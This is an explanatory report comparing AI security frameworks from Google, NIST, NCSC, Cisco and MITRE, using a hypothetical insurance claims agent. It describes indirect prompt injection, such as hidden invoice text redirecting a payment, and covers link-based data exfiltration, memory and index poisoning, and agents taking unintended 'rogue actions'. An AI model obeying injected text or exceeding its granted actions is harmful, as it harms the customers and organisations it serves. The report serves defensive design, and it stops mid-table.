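# Security Blueprints for AI Systems: What They Recommend and Whether It Works

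## What a security blueprint for AI is, and which parts of a system it protects

A security blueprint for AI is a document that names the parts of an AI system, the risks to those parts, and the controls (technical or organisational safeguards) that reduce those risks. Government cyber agencies, standards bodies, research institutes and technology companies publish these blueprints. The usual reader works for a bank, hospital or insurer that has connected somebody else's model to its own documents and software. She has to decide what to secure before the system goes live.

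Much of the advice is ordinary computer security. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom point out that AI systems run on the same kinds of hardware, software and networks as other IT, and advise organisations to protect these systems within their existing security programmes. The rest addresses a weakness specific to language models.

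### The parts of a language-model application

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the weights, and the code that computes with them. It takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The *model server* is the software and machines that load the weights and answer requests. Many organisations never run one, because they send their prompts over the internet to a company that does. According to *SAIF risk map components*, a page of Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), an organisation that stores and serves its own model should consider the same storage and serving risks as the model's creator. The organisation also has to install framework code, which usually ships separately from the weights.

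The weights contain nothing about yesterday's email or the small print of a particular policy. *Retrieval* supplies this information. A separate store holds the organisation's documents in searchable form, and when a request comes in, software finds the best-matching passages and pastes them into the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The system described so far only produces text. An *agent* also acts by using *tools*, which are functions that query a database, send a message or move money. The model only emits text that requests a tool and supplies the parameters. An ordinary program parses that text, runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model emits a final answer. A builder who wants to enforce a rule with certainty has to do so in that program or in the systems beyond it.

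Many agents also keep a *memory*, a file of notes that the program adds to later prompts. Every agent needs an *identity*. It logs in to other systems with a secret key or token, and those systems check only that credential, so anyone who steals it can act as the agent. The *network* determines which of these machines can reach which others. An application shows the output to a person, usually in a browser.

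### A claims assistant, and one request through it

A hypothetical insurer wants to settle small claims faster. It downloads an open-weight model (one with published weights that anyone can run) and runs it on its own machines. It builds an index of policy documents and past customer emails. It gives the agent three tools, for reading the claims mailbox, sending email, and approving payments of up to £200. A claims handler sees a summary of each case in a browser but does not sign off these payments.

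A customer writes that her dishwasher has leaked, and attaches a plumber's invoice for £140. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, go through an agent's workflow stage by stage and name the weakness at each. Applied to the claims assistant, with the installation added at the front, their walk looks like this:

1. *Installation.* Months before the first claim, the insurer's engineers fetch the weights from a public model hub, the framework code from a package site, and perhaps a tool from a vendor. Strangers wrote all of it, and some of it runs as code.
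2. *The email arrives.* Its arrival starts the agent, with no employee present. Anyone who has the address can write the body and the attachments.
3. *The application builds the prompt.* It joins the insurer's standing instructions, the email, the invoice, the notes from memory and a description of each tool. If a vendor supplied a tool, the vendor's description goes in too, and Google's *Focus on Agents* warns that a deceptive description can trick an agent into harmful actions.
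4. *Retrieval adds passages.* Some are policy clauses. Others are old customer emails, which is to say more text from strangers.
5. *The model plans and requests tools.* It requests the plumber's earlier message from the mailbox, and that message joins the prompt as well. Each further round of the loop gives hostile text another chance to take over the plan.
6. *The tools act.* The payment goes out and so does a confirmation. Nothing new enters here, but text that entered earlier turns into money and outgoing mail.
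7. *The agent saves a note.* If a hostile sentence ends up in memory as a "fact" about a customer, it comes back at step 3 of some later, unrelated claim.
8. *The browser shows the summary.* If the output contains a link to an image, the browser may fetch it automatically, and the link's address can carry customer data to an attacker's server.

Of all the text that reaches the model during this request, the insurer wrote only the standing instructions, the policy clauses and the descriptions of its own tools.

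The paper from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describes a similar hypothetical scenario. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action in them was taken by a trusted identity. Every step of the attack relies on access the company had granted.

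### Why instructions and data cannot be kept apart

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page that the system processes. Customers reach the claims assistant only by mail, so almost any injection against it will be indirect. For example, a line in white type at the foot of the invoice could tell the assistant to approve a £200 payment to a different account.

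Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem before, called SQL injection. If a website's code pastes the surname from a web form into a database command, a visitor can type a fragment of a command instead of a name and make the database run it. Parameterised queries solve this problem. The developer sends the command and the surname separately, so the database never interprets the surname as part of a command, whatever it contains.

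Language models have no such second channel, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. The standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the stranger's email all join one sequence of tokens, and the model computes the next token from the whole sequence. A developer can put markers around the email to label it as data, but the markers are also tokens. They influence what the model is likely to do next but do not enforce a rule. Google recommends special control tokens for this purpose, although Díaz and colleagues, also writing for Google, acknowledge that current architectures do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. David C tentatively concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL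 injection.

David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a fraudster who cannot approve a payment might write to an assistant that can. If no filter reliably prevents this, the builder has to limit what a confused assistant can do. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing.

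Under this rule, the claims assistant must not approve payments after processing a claimant's email, because the claimant has no right to approve them. The insurer therefore loses the function it built the system for. A less restrictive design puts a deterministic control (a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model) in front of the payment tool. For example, the control could allow payments only to the bank account already on the policy, and only up to £200. An injected instruction may still take over the model, but it can't redirect the money. A dishonest policyholder could still persuade the assistant to pay up to £200 for a leak that never happened.

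Díaz and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. Fixed restrictions ignore context and can severely limit a versatile agent, but the model's own judgment doesn't provide a strong enough guarantee, so they recommend layering the two. How much usefulness a builder should give up for certainty remains an open question, and the answer is probably different for an assistant that drafts replies than for one that makes payments.

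### Other attacks

*Data poisoning* means planting false or malicious material in the data from which a model learns or retrieves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) considers poisoning of training data difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. But it records real cases in systems that kept learning from what the public sent them. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter, and somebody fed doctored ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. The claims assistant's weights stay fixed, but its index grows with every customer email, so an attacker could poison the index instead.

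In *model theft*, an intruder copies the weight files from storage or from the server, or an outsider sends the model many queries and reconstructs it from the answers. According to research that NIST cites, exact reconstruction is impossible, and the realistic aim is a copy that performs about as well. The claims assistant uses a model that anyone can download, so a thief would gain little by stealing it unless the insurer has tuned it on its own claims. But NIST also observes that theft is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who has the weights can mount stronger ones. With an open-weight model, an attacker already has the weights and can test injections on a private copy until one works.

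*Resource exhaustion* means making the system do so much work that it slows down or stops. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* distinguishes sheer volume of requests from "sponge examples", inputs crafted to consume as much computation as possible. With an agent, a single email that keeps the loop searching and replanning can also tie up the server while other customers wait. Limits on the number of requests help against volume, but the insurer would also need to cap the rounds per claim to guard against an email like this.

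### Risk lists, control catalogues and architectures

The blueprints share a vocabulary. A *risk* combines a possible harm to some part of the system with the chance that it happens. A *control catalogue* is a numbered list of controls that an organisation selects from. The most important catalogue here is NIST's SP 800-53. Its entry AC-06, for example, is *least privilege*, which means giving a user, program or agent only the access its task needs. An *overlay* is a selection from a catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. NIST (2026) outlined how it derives overlays for AI. It matches known attacks to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the selection to the use. A *crosswalk* is a table that matches one framework's entries to another's. NIST's proposed overlay format includes a small crosswalk, a line under each control for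 the identifiers of the relevant attacks in NIST's taxonomy. A *reference architecture* is a diagram of a generic system that shows its components, the boundaries between them, and where each control goes.

Published blueprints fall roughly into three kinds, and the hostile invoice is a fair test of what each offers the insurer.

*Risk lists* name and sometimes rank what can go wrong. The best-known rankings come from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The insurer can learn from such a list that indirect prompt injection exists and deserves early attention, but it learns less about where in its own system to act. Lists also differ so much in how finely they divide risks that their lengths are hardly comparable. Google lists fifteen risks, while Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, count 112 "subtechniques" of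 attack. They also grade other frameworks on seven dimensions, including supply chains and multi-agent systems, and find gaps in MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attackers' techniques), NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists. Cisco's own framework gets full marks on all seven, but this is weak evidence because Cisco is a vendor rating its own work.

*Control catalogues* start from the safeguards. They suit auditors, who can check entries one by one, and they connect AI to work the insurer has already done. But the entries predate the problem. NIST's outline, which covers AI that makes predictions but not AI that writes text, proposes SI-10, "Information Input Validation", among its controls. A program can check a date or a policy number against a format, but no format distinguishes a legitimate invoice from one containing a malicious instruction, so the insurer could tick this entry and still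 be exposed to attack.

*Architectures* start from a generic diagram of an AI system. The insurer can find the connection between the agent and the payment system, see which control the diagram places there, and build it. But if the diagram omits a connection that the insurer has, perhaps the one to the old emails in the index, the architecture provides no control for it.

Many documents combine more than one kind of blueprint. Google (2025) describes its risk map as a "conceptual system architecture", but it is equally a list of risks and controls for them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* arranges threats and controls by phase, from design through development and deployment to operation.

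### How the guidance grew

Google's Secure AI Framework and the first intergovernmental guidelines both date from 2023. Google presented its framework as an adaptation of familiar practices, such as reviewing, testing and controlling the software supply chain. On 26 November of that year, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2023), and the UK's NCSC released their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which 23 cyber security organisations endorsed. NIST published its taxonomy of attacks in January 2024 and a final revision in March 2025. Attention then moved to agents. Díaz and colleagues' paper came out in May 2025, and Google's site now has a separate section on agents beside the original fifteen risks. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, two of them agent systems. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced the joint paper on agents, written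 by agencies from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. NIST plans to finish its overlays in 2027 if resources allow. As of October 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had an outline of only the overlay for predictive AI. The page's title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write that instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

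## Google's Secure AI Framework: a map from fifteen risks to controls

Google developed its Secure AI Framework for internal use before publishing a version of it, according to Google's *Why SAIF?*. The framework centers on a risk map, a diagram of an AI system that shows where fifteen risks arise and which controls address each one. An insurer should be able to look up a risk, find the part of its own system where the risk arises, and see which controls to apply, though this works better for some risks than for others.

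### How the map is built

Google divides the system into four layers. The data layer covers the original sources, the filtering and the finished training set. The infrastructure layer contains the framework code, the training process, the storage and the model server. The model layer is the model plus the software that handles its inputs and outputs. The application layer is the product people use, along with any agent it calls.

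For each risk, Google then marks where it enters the system ("introduced"), where somebody could notice it ("exposed"), and where an organisation can act against it ("mitigated"). These places can be far apart. Poisoned data can enter anywhere between the original source and the training run, and may be noticed only when the finished model behaves oddly, but the remedies apply early in development. The insurer downloads a finished model, so it could notice the odd behaviour but do little about it except switch models.

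Each entry also names who should act. A model's *creator* trains or develops it, and a *consumer* builds a product with it. Google's *Risks* assigns four risks to creators alone: data poisoning, unauthorised training data, tampering with a model's source, and excessive handling of user data. It assigns five to consumers alone: denial of service, reverse engineering of the model through queries, insecure plugins and other integrated components, insecure output, and rogue actions (an agent doing something nobody intended). Creators and consumers share the other six: model theft, tampering with the deployed model, prompt injection, evasion (small changes to an input that make the model misjudge it), disclosure of sensitive data, and inference of sensitive data.

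The insurer is a consumer, but it stores and serves its own copy of the model. Google's *Controls* also assigns most of the safeguards against poisoning and source tampering to consumers that store models. However, an engineer who filtered the list of risks by her company's role would miss those two risks.

Google still counts fifteen risks, but version 2.0 of its framework adds a separate risk map for agents. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced this version in October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The extension adds components, including memory, tools and retrieved content, but no new risks. Google takes sensitive data disclosure and rogue actions from the original fifteen and attaches three controls to them: agent user control, agent permissions and agent observability. Google labels only agent observability as new. It also provides a questionnaire, the *Agent Risk Self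 Assessment*, to help security staff work out which risks apply to their agents.

The map works poorly for retrieval. Google names data poisoning as the main risk to retrieved content, which is right for the claims assistant. But the control for removing poisoned data covers only training and evaluation data. The other four controls against poisoning keep track of stored data and models, restrict who can access them, verify that nobody has altered them, and require secure tools. None of these would stop a hostile email, because it enters the index by the normal route.

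### Two risks traced through the claims assistant

Google calls prompt injection inherent in AI models, so the map places the remedies in the model's training and around the model. Sensitive data disclosure has more causes and does not require an attacker. For example, the claims assistant could retrieve another customer's old email and quote it in a reply. An attacker could also get an agent to send data out, and Google lists several ways, such as an email, a shared document or a web address with the data embedded in it.

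The table gives every control that Google ties specifically to either risk. The last column applies each one to the claims assistant.

| Control | Who implements it | Prompt injection | Sensitive data disclosure | What the insurer would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation and sanitization | Creator, consumer | Yes | No | Strip invisible text from emails and invoices, and screen them and the retrieved passages for text that reads like an instruction |
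| Output validation and sanitization | Creator, consumer | Yes | Yes | Check each tool request before it runs, remove image links from the summary, search outgoing mail for other customers' details |
| Adversarial training and testing | Creator, consumer | Yes | Yes | Choose a model whose creator trained it to resist injections, and attack the assistant with hostile invoices before launch |
| Privacy enhancing technologies | Creator | No | Yes | Remove names and account numbers from past claims before tuning the model on them, if it ever does so |
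| User data management | Creator, consumer | No | Yes | Keep prompts and logs only in the ways customers have consented to |
| User transparency and controls | Consumer | No | Yes | Tell claimants that an AI system reads their mail, and give them choices about their data |
| Agent user control | Consumer | No | Yes | Have a claims handler approve payments and outgoing emails |
| Agent permissions | Consumer | No | Yes | Let the mailbox tool open only this claimant's messages, and the email tool write only to the address on the policy |
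| Agent observability | Consumer | No | Yes | Log every tool request with its parameters |

Eight more controls apply across the whole map. Four concern assurance: red teaming (staged attacks on one's own system), vulnerability management, threat detection and incident response. The insurer might set an alert for a sudden rise in payments and decide in advance who can switch off the payment tool. The other four concern governance: policies and education for users, the same for employees, a check that each product meets the security requirements before release, and an ongoing record of the remaining risk.

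The prompt-injection column is short, and it leaves out the controls that matter most for the hostile invoice. Input screening and adversarial training are both meant to keep the model from following the invoice's hidden instruction. If they fail, the insurer depends on limits to what the agent can do, but Google lists those controls, agent permissions and agent user control, under rogue actions. Google does warn that an injection does more damage where the risk of rogue actions is also present, but a hurried reader could miss the connection and buy only an input filter.

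Output validation is harder to classify as deterministic or not. The framework defines it as blocking, nullifying or sanitising insecure output before it reaches other software or a person. That covers both a second model that estimates whether an email looks suspicious, which is not deterministic, and ten lines of code that compare the payee's account number with the one on the policy, which are.

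Google's own pages are also inconsistent about which controls address which risks. *Risks* lists three controls for sensitive data disclosure, while *Controls* lists eight, perhaps because Google updated one page for agents before the other. *Risks* gives output validation as the only control for insecure model output, but the output validation entry in *Controls* omits that risk. A builder should check both the controls listed for each risk and the risks listed for each control.

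Some controls also conflict. A full log of the claims assistant's tool requests will contain customers' bank details and descriptions of their homes, so better observability creates another store of sensitive data that user data management has to cover.

### Three principles for agents

Díaz and colleagues organise Google's advice on agents around three principles. The first is that every agent must have well-defined human controllers, whose instructions the system must reliably distinguish from everything else the agent reads. A customer's email starts the claims assistant, but the customer shouldn't control it. The insurer would have to name a controller, presumably the claims handler.

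Software outside the model can meet part of the requirement, even though the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. If the handler approves a payment by clicking a button that the application draws, text in the invoice cannot approve it. The text can still mislead the handler, though, because she bases her decision on a summary that the same model wrote.

Google's documents differ on when an agent needs approval. The agent user control in *Controls* calls for approval of *any* action that alters user data or is taken on the user's behalf. Díaz and colleagues require confirmation only for critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data or authorising significant payments. The insurer's plan to settle small claims without sign-off would violate the first rule, and whether it violates the second depends on whether £200 is significant.

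The second principle is that an agent's powers must be limited. Díaz and colleagues want hard upper limits that the agent cannot raise for itself. They also go beyond ordinary least privilege and want permissions to change with the task, so that an agent asked for creative writing can't delete files. For the claims assistant, this would mean switching off the payment tool when a customer has only asked about her renewal date. But if the model decides what the email is about, an injected sentence can influence that decision. *Controls* refers to "trusted contextual information", and a record of the customer's open claim in the insurer's own database would be a better basis for deciding whether to enable the payment tool.

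The third principle is that actions, and planning where feasible, must be observable. Logs should cover inputs, tools invoked, parameters, outputs and ideally the intermediate reasoning. Developers should also label each action by properties such as whether it only reads data or changes something. Automated checks can use these labels too, for example to apply different rules to payments and lookups.

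### Fixed rules and model judgement

To enforce these principles, Díaz and colleagues combine two layers of defence. The first is a set of deterministic controls, which Google calls *policy engines*. When the model requests a tool, the engine intercepts the request, checks it against written rules, and either allows the action, blocks it, or prompts the user to decide. In the paper's example, an engine blocks any purchase above $500 and requires confirmation between $100 and $500. If those limits were in pounds, the £140 dishwasher invoice would go to the handler for confirmation.

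An engine can also consider the agent's recent history. One rule in the paper stops an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. For the claims assistant, "suspicious" is hard to define because almost every claim starts with text from a stranger. If the insurer counts all such text as suspicious, the rule stops every reply to a customer, but if it counts only text from known bad senders, the rule won't stop a new attacker.

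Difficulties like this lead Díaz and colleagues to conclude that fixed rules aren't enough. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be sending a summary the user asked for or leaking the contents to an attacker, and a simple rule would treat both the same way. An agent with many tools can also combine actions in far more ways than anyone can write rules for.

The second layer of defence uses AI models. Developers can train the main model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. They can add a *guard model*, usually a smaller one, that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or suspicious. They can also use a model to estimate the chance that an agent's plan will lead to a bad outcome, so that a risky plan goes to a person or triggers stricter rules. These defences can use context and may recognise attacks that no rule covers. But their outputs vary, new attacks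 can fool them, and nobody can predict how they will fail. Díaz and colleagues therefore consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

The argument is strongest for general-purpose agents. The claims assistant has three tools and one job, so the insurer can list nearly every permitted action: pay the account on the policy, up to £200, once per claim, and write only to the address on file. An invented invoice breaks none of these rules, and a model might notice that the plumber's address doesn't exist, but this is more a check on fraud than a defence of the system. No comparable list of rules exists for an assistant with access to someone's whole computer, so its security depends much more on the second layer.

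Díaz and colleagues give reasons and examples for combining the two layers, but no measurements of how many attacks get through either layer or both together. They recommend continual testing instead, including repeat tests of old fixes, variations on known attacks and red teams. An insurer that adopts the design would have to make its own measurements.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

In the summer of 2025, Google promised in *A summer of security* to donate the framework's data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards consortium OASIS Open. CoSAI announced the donation on 16 September in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), which included a commitment to keep updating and expanding the map. Google still has strong influence over the map. CoSAI lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as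 co-chairs of its governing board.

The coalition has published the map, now called CoSAI-RM, in a public code repository, and any developer can take part in the technical work. Santos has written a guide to using it. CoSAI summarises his method as four phases, starting with a risk assessment organised by role and ending with security checks built into how a team develops and releases software. A separate CoSAI group is working on a taxonomy of risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard for measuring readiness. Shared data might at least make mismatches like those between Google's two pages easier to catch.

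### Putting weights on the controls

Google's map links controls to risks but doesn't estimate how much each control reduces a risk or what it costs. Under sensitive data disclosure, it lists a notice telling claimants about AI and a restriction on which mailboxes the agent can open without ranking them, though only the restriction would stop a leak. Counting controls doesn't show how well a system is protected either, because the total depends on which page is used. An insurer with the three safeguards listed for this risk in *Risks* would have complete coverage by that page but only three of the eight controls listed in *Controls*.

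Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, propose a way to weight controls, and work it through for a model of a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. They draw an *attack-defence tree*. The attacker's goal is at the root, the steps towards it form the branches, and controls attach to the steps they make harder. Each step gets an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for rating software flaws:

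E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors measure how remote an attacker can be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a legitimate user has to do something. Higher scores mean easier attacks. The easiest step sets the score when an attacker can choose between steps, and the hardest sets it when he needs several.

In their tree, prompt injection has two stages. The attacker first gains control of the channel that carries prompts, in one of five ways: taking over a user's account, taking over a user's computer, misusing their own account, stealing an access key, or intercepting traffic. Taking over the computer is the easiest, with a score of 3.89. The second stage, delivering the injection, also scores 3.89, and so does the whole path. Adding 3.60 for the harm of manipulated medical guidance and rounding up gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Nagaraja and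 Bahsi then recompute the path under four sets of controls, with costs on a scale from 1 (a minor configuration change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

| Controls added | Gaining the channel | Delivering the injection | Whole path | Severity | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protection of users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protection of all five routes | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
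| Prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| All five routes, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The most useful result, in the last row, is that human approval does not lower the score once the hospital has protected all five routes, because the first stage is already the bottleneck. Human approval is also the most expensive control in the set. Google's map cannot show this kind of redundancy. For a different path, in which an attacker manipulates the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, controls on execution alone lower the score to 1.62. These controls include lists of permitted tasks and checks on their order, so they are similar to Google's policy engines.

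The numbers rest on Nagaraja and Bahsi's judgement. They took the starting scores from published vulnerabilities in other software that they consider comparable, and based the reductions on their own decisions about which factor each control changes. For instance, they assume that marking off the untrusted parts of a prompt raises the complexity of an injection from low to high, which cuts its score from 3.89 to 2.22 at cost level 1. Nobody tested this by attacking a system. David C points out that such markers are themselves only tokens, which gives some reason to doubt that so large a reduction is justified. A hospital also can't infer what share of attacks would now fail from a fall in the score from 3.89 to 1.62, or 58 per cent.

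The scale is also coarse. Complexity can only be low or high, so once one guardrail has raised it to high, a second or third can't raise it further. Before any controls, thirteen of the fifteen branches in the paper's three trees have a severity of 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering, attribute it to their modelling choices, and advise using the scores for ranking and comparison. They also leave logging and alerts out of the calculation, reasoning that these reduce losses after an attack without making the attack harder. This is reasonable, but it means that Google's entire third principle has no effect on the scores.

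The insurer can't copy the hospital's ranking, because anyone with its address can put text in front of the model. An attacker needs no stolen account or privileges to gain the channel, so that stage scores 3.89 by the same formula, and stronger logins won't lower it. Guardrails would bring the path's score to 2.22, and a handler's approval would bring it to 1.62. The control that was redundant in the hospital makes a difference here. The £200 cap would not change the score, because Nagaraja and Bahsi hold the harm of a successful attack fixed throughout. To give the cap any weight, the insurer would have to recalculate the harm using its own figures for what a bad payment costs.

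## NIST's overlays and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix: AI risks in control catalogues

An insurer that has passed security audits for years already has a numbered list of controls, and its auditors will expect those controls to cover the claims assistant. The list may come from NIST's SP 800-53, which US federal contractors have to implement, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. Using the existing list is practical because each control already has an owner in the company and a file of evidence. But NIST wrote these controls for ordinary IT, so somebody has to map attacks on AI to them. If the mapping is poor, the insurer can meet every control and still pay the hostile invoice.

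### How an overlay adapts a control

Each control in SP 800-53 has a requirement, which states what the organisation must do, and a discussion that explains it. Many requirements contain blanks, called parameters, for details such as how often to do something. Some controls also have enhancements, numbered in brackets, that add to the base control. NIST groups the controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact, depending on how much harm a breach could do.

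NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the writer of an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for a particular application and fill in parameters. The writer can start from a baseline or work without one, according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*. For its AI overlays, NIST proposes to assume that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, but it has asked reviewers for alternatives.

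In its January 2026 outline of the overlay for predictive AI, NIST worked through eleven controls as examples but filled in a parameter for only one. That control, RA-05 (Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning), requires an organisation to scan its systems for weaknesses. The catalogue leaves the timing as a blank for an "organization-defined frequency and/or randomly in accordance with organization-defined process", so a company could write "every quarter" and comply. NIST's adaptation calls for scans when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses based on its own risk assessment. The reason is that AI systems have parts that existing scans may not cover, such as machine-learning frameworks, model files and specialised libraries with frequent updates.

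Under the adapted control, if the insurer replaces the claims assistant's model two weeks after a quarterly scan, it has to scan again straight away. But vulnerability scanners mostly look for known software flaws, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in an invoice isn't a flaw of that kind. The insurer could therefore comply fully with the control without learning anything about prompt injection.

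NIST adapts AC-06, least privilege, by changing only the discussion. The catalogue's requirement already covers programs that act on behalf of users. In the new text, NIST specifies that least privilege applies to machine identities, including services and AI agents. It suggests giving each training pipeline, model server and monitoring agent a unique identity, and limiting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST expects that the access people and programs need will change over the system's life, so granting permissions once at the start is not enough.

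If the insurer followed this advice, it couldn't run its index builder, model server and agent under one all-purpose login. But the new text's stated purpose is to limit access to the model to authorised people, while the greater danger in the claims assistant is the model's own access to the payment system. An agent overlay from NIST would need to cover which tools an agent's identity may use, with which parameters, and on whose behalf.

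The remaining nine examples also change only the discussion. NIST's format has a column for changes to the requirement, but it is empty for all eleven examples. Six of the eleven controls are outside the moderate baseline, so adopting them would mean new work. An organisation that meets the baseline already has the other five, and the overlay offers advice on applying them to AI. NIST lists another 48 candidates by name only and invites reviewers to propose controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

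NIST's guidance for one control would be misleading if it were reused for language models. Under SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands, NIST advises that software should parse incoming data for system commands, much as programs identify SQL injection. This is reasonable for predictive AI, such as the model in one of NIST's two use cases, which screens job applicants' résumés and predicts how well each candidate will do. A parser could recognise a database command in a résumé because database commands have a fixed grammar. But an instruction to pay a different account is an ordinary English sentence, and David C argued that prompt injection is not SQL injection. An insurer that read the same advice in an overlay for generative AI might buy a parser and believe it had solved prompt injection.

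### Five use cases and one outline

NIST plans an overview volume, IR 8605, and four volumes of overlays for the five use cases it proposed in August 2025. Only one of the five use cases has moved beyond the concept paper.

| Use case | Planned volume | Latest document for the use case |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| Adapting and using generative AI | IR 8605B | Concept paper, August 2025 |
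| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| Using a single agent | IR 8605D | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| Using multiple agents | IR 8605D | Concept paper, August 2025 |

The claims assistant is a single agent built on a generative model, so the insurer would need both volumes B and D. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in this way. The volume for developers starts instead from practices NIST has already published for developing generative models securely and managing their misuse. NIST wants to map SP 800-53 to these practices.

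As of January 2026, NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay by the US government's third fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 June. But NIST had not released a public draft of any overlay by 20 October 2026, when it last updated its project page.

In the October update, NIST also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). Executive Order 14434, which prompted the new name, doesn't change the range of technologies covered, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. NIST hasn't altered its earlier documents, so the January outline uses the term "Predictive AI", while the project page that links to it uses "Predictive SI". This makes it harder to match frameworks by their wording. Mondaq also says federal terms could diverge from those in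 international standards, state laws and companies' own policies.

The taxonomy of attacks behind the overlays is changing too. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft with the same title as its 2025 taxonomy but a new number, SP 2400-102, and set a comment deadline of 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The index should help with the agent overlays, because NIST builds an overlay by matching attacks to controls. But the January outline uses identifiers from the 2025 edition, so somebody will have to check whether its matches still hold.

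### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also developing a Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, which is broader and less detailed than the overlays. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, on 16 December 2025. The team came from NIST and MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that maintains the ATLAS catalogue. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release an initial public draft later that year.

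A profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to the shared concerns of a group of organisations, and NIST has written earlier ones for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. The framework consists of outcomes, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that people and programs have only the access they need, and a control such as AC-06 describes what an organisation does to achieve it. An executive might use the profile to decide what the company should achieve, and engineers might use the overlays to work out how.

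Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* lists three areas that the draft profile covers: securing the parts of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first concerns the claims assistant. The third would matter to the insurer even if it had no assistant, because a fraudster can use AI to write convincing emails to its staff.

The profile also proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each of the framework's subcategories. Neither Google's map nor the format of NIST's overlays includes a ranking. But the profile's priorities apply to broad outcomes, so a security manager can use them to plan a year's work but not to decide whether to restrict the assistant's payees or its mailbox access first.

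### SAFE-AI: from an attack technique to a list of controls

MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) links AI attacks to controls in SP 800-53. MITRE published it in April 2025, four months before NIST's concept paper, because NIST had not yet issued guidance of this kind. It is written for US federal security assessors, who check whether a system's controls are in place.

The method starts with forty threats, most of them tied to a technique in ATLAS. For each threat, Kressel and colleagues describe the concern, then list relevant controls for up to four parts of the system: the environment (infrastructure and network), the AI platform (the application and other software), the model, and the data for training and tuning it. They also describe the residual risk, the risk that remains after the organisation has applied the controls. The lists draw on 100 controls, and an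 appendix gives questions about each that an assessor can ask the system's owner, with sample answers.

The hostile invoice is an example of indirect prompt injection, which is part of ATLAS technique AML.T0051. Kressel and colleagues list six controls for this threat and assign all of them to the AI platform. The last two columns of the table below show how the controls apply to the claims assistant.

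| Control | What the insurer might do | Effect on the hostile invoice |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Let the payment tool pay only the account on the policy | The payment software rejects the stranger's account |
| AU-06, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Have somebody review the log of tool requests | The reviewer may find a bad payment afterwards |
| CM-05, Access Restrictions for Change | Let only named engineers edit the standing instructions and the list of tools | None, because the invoice edits neither |
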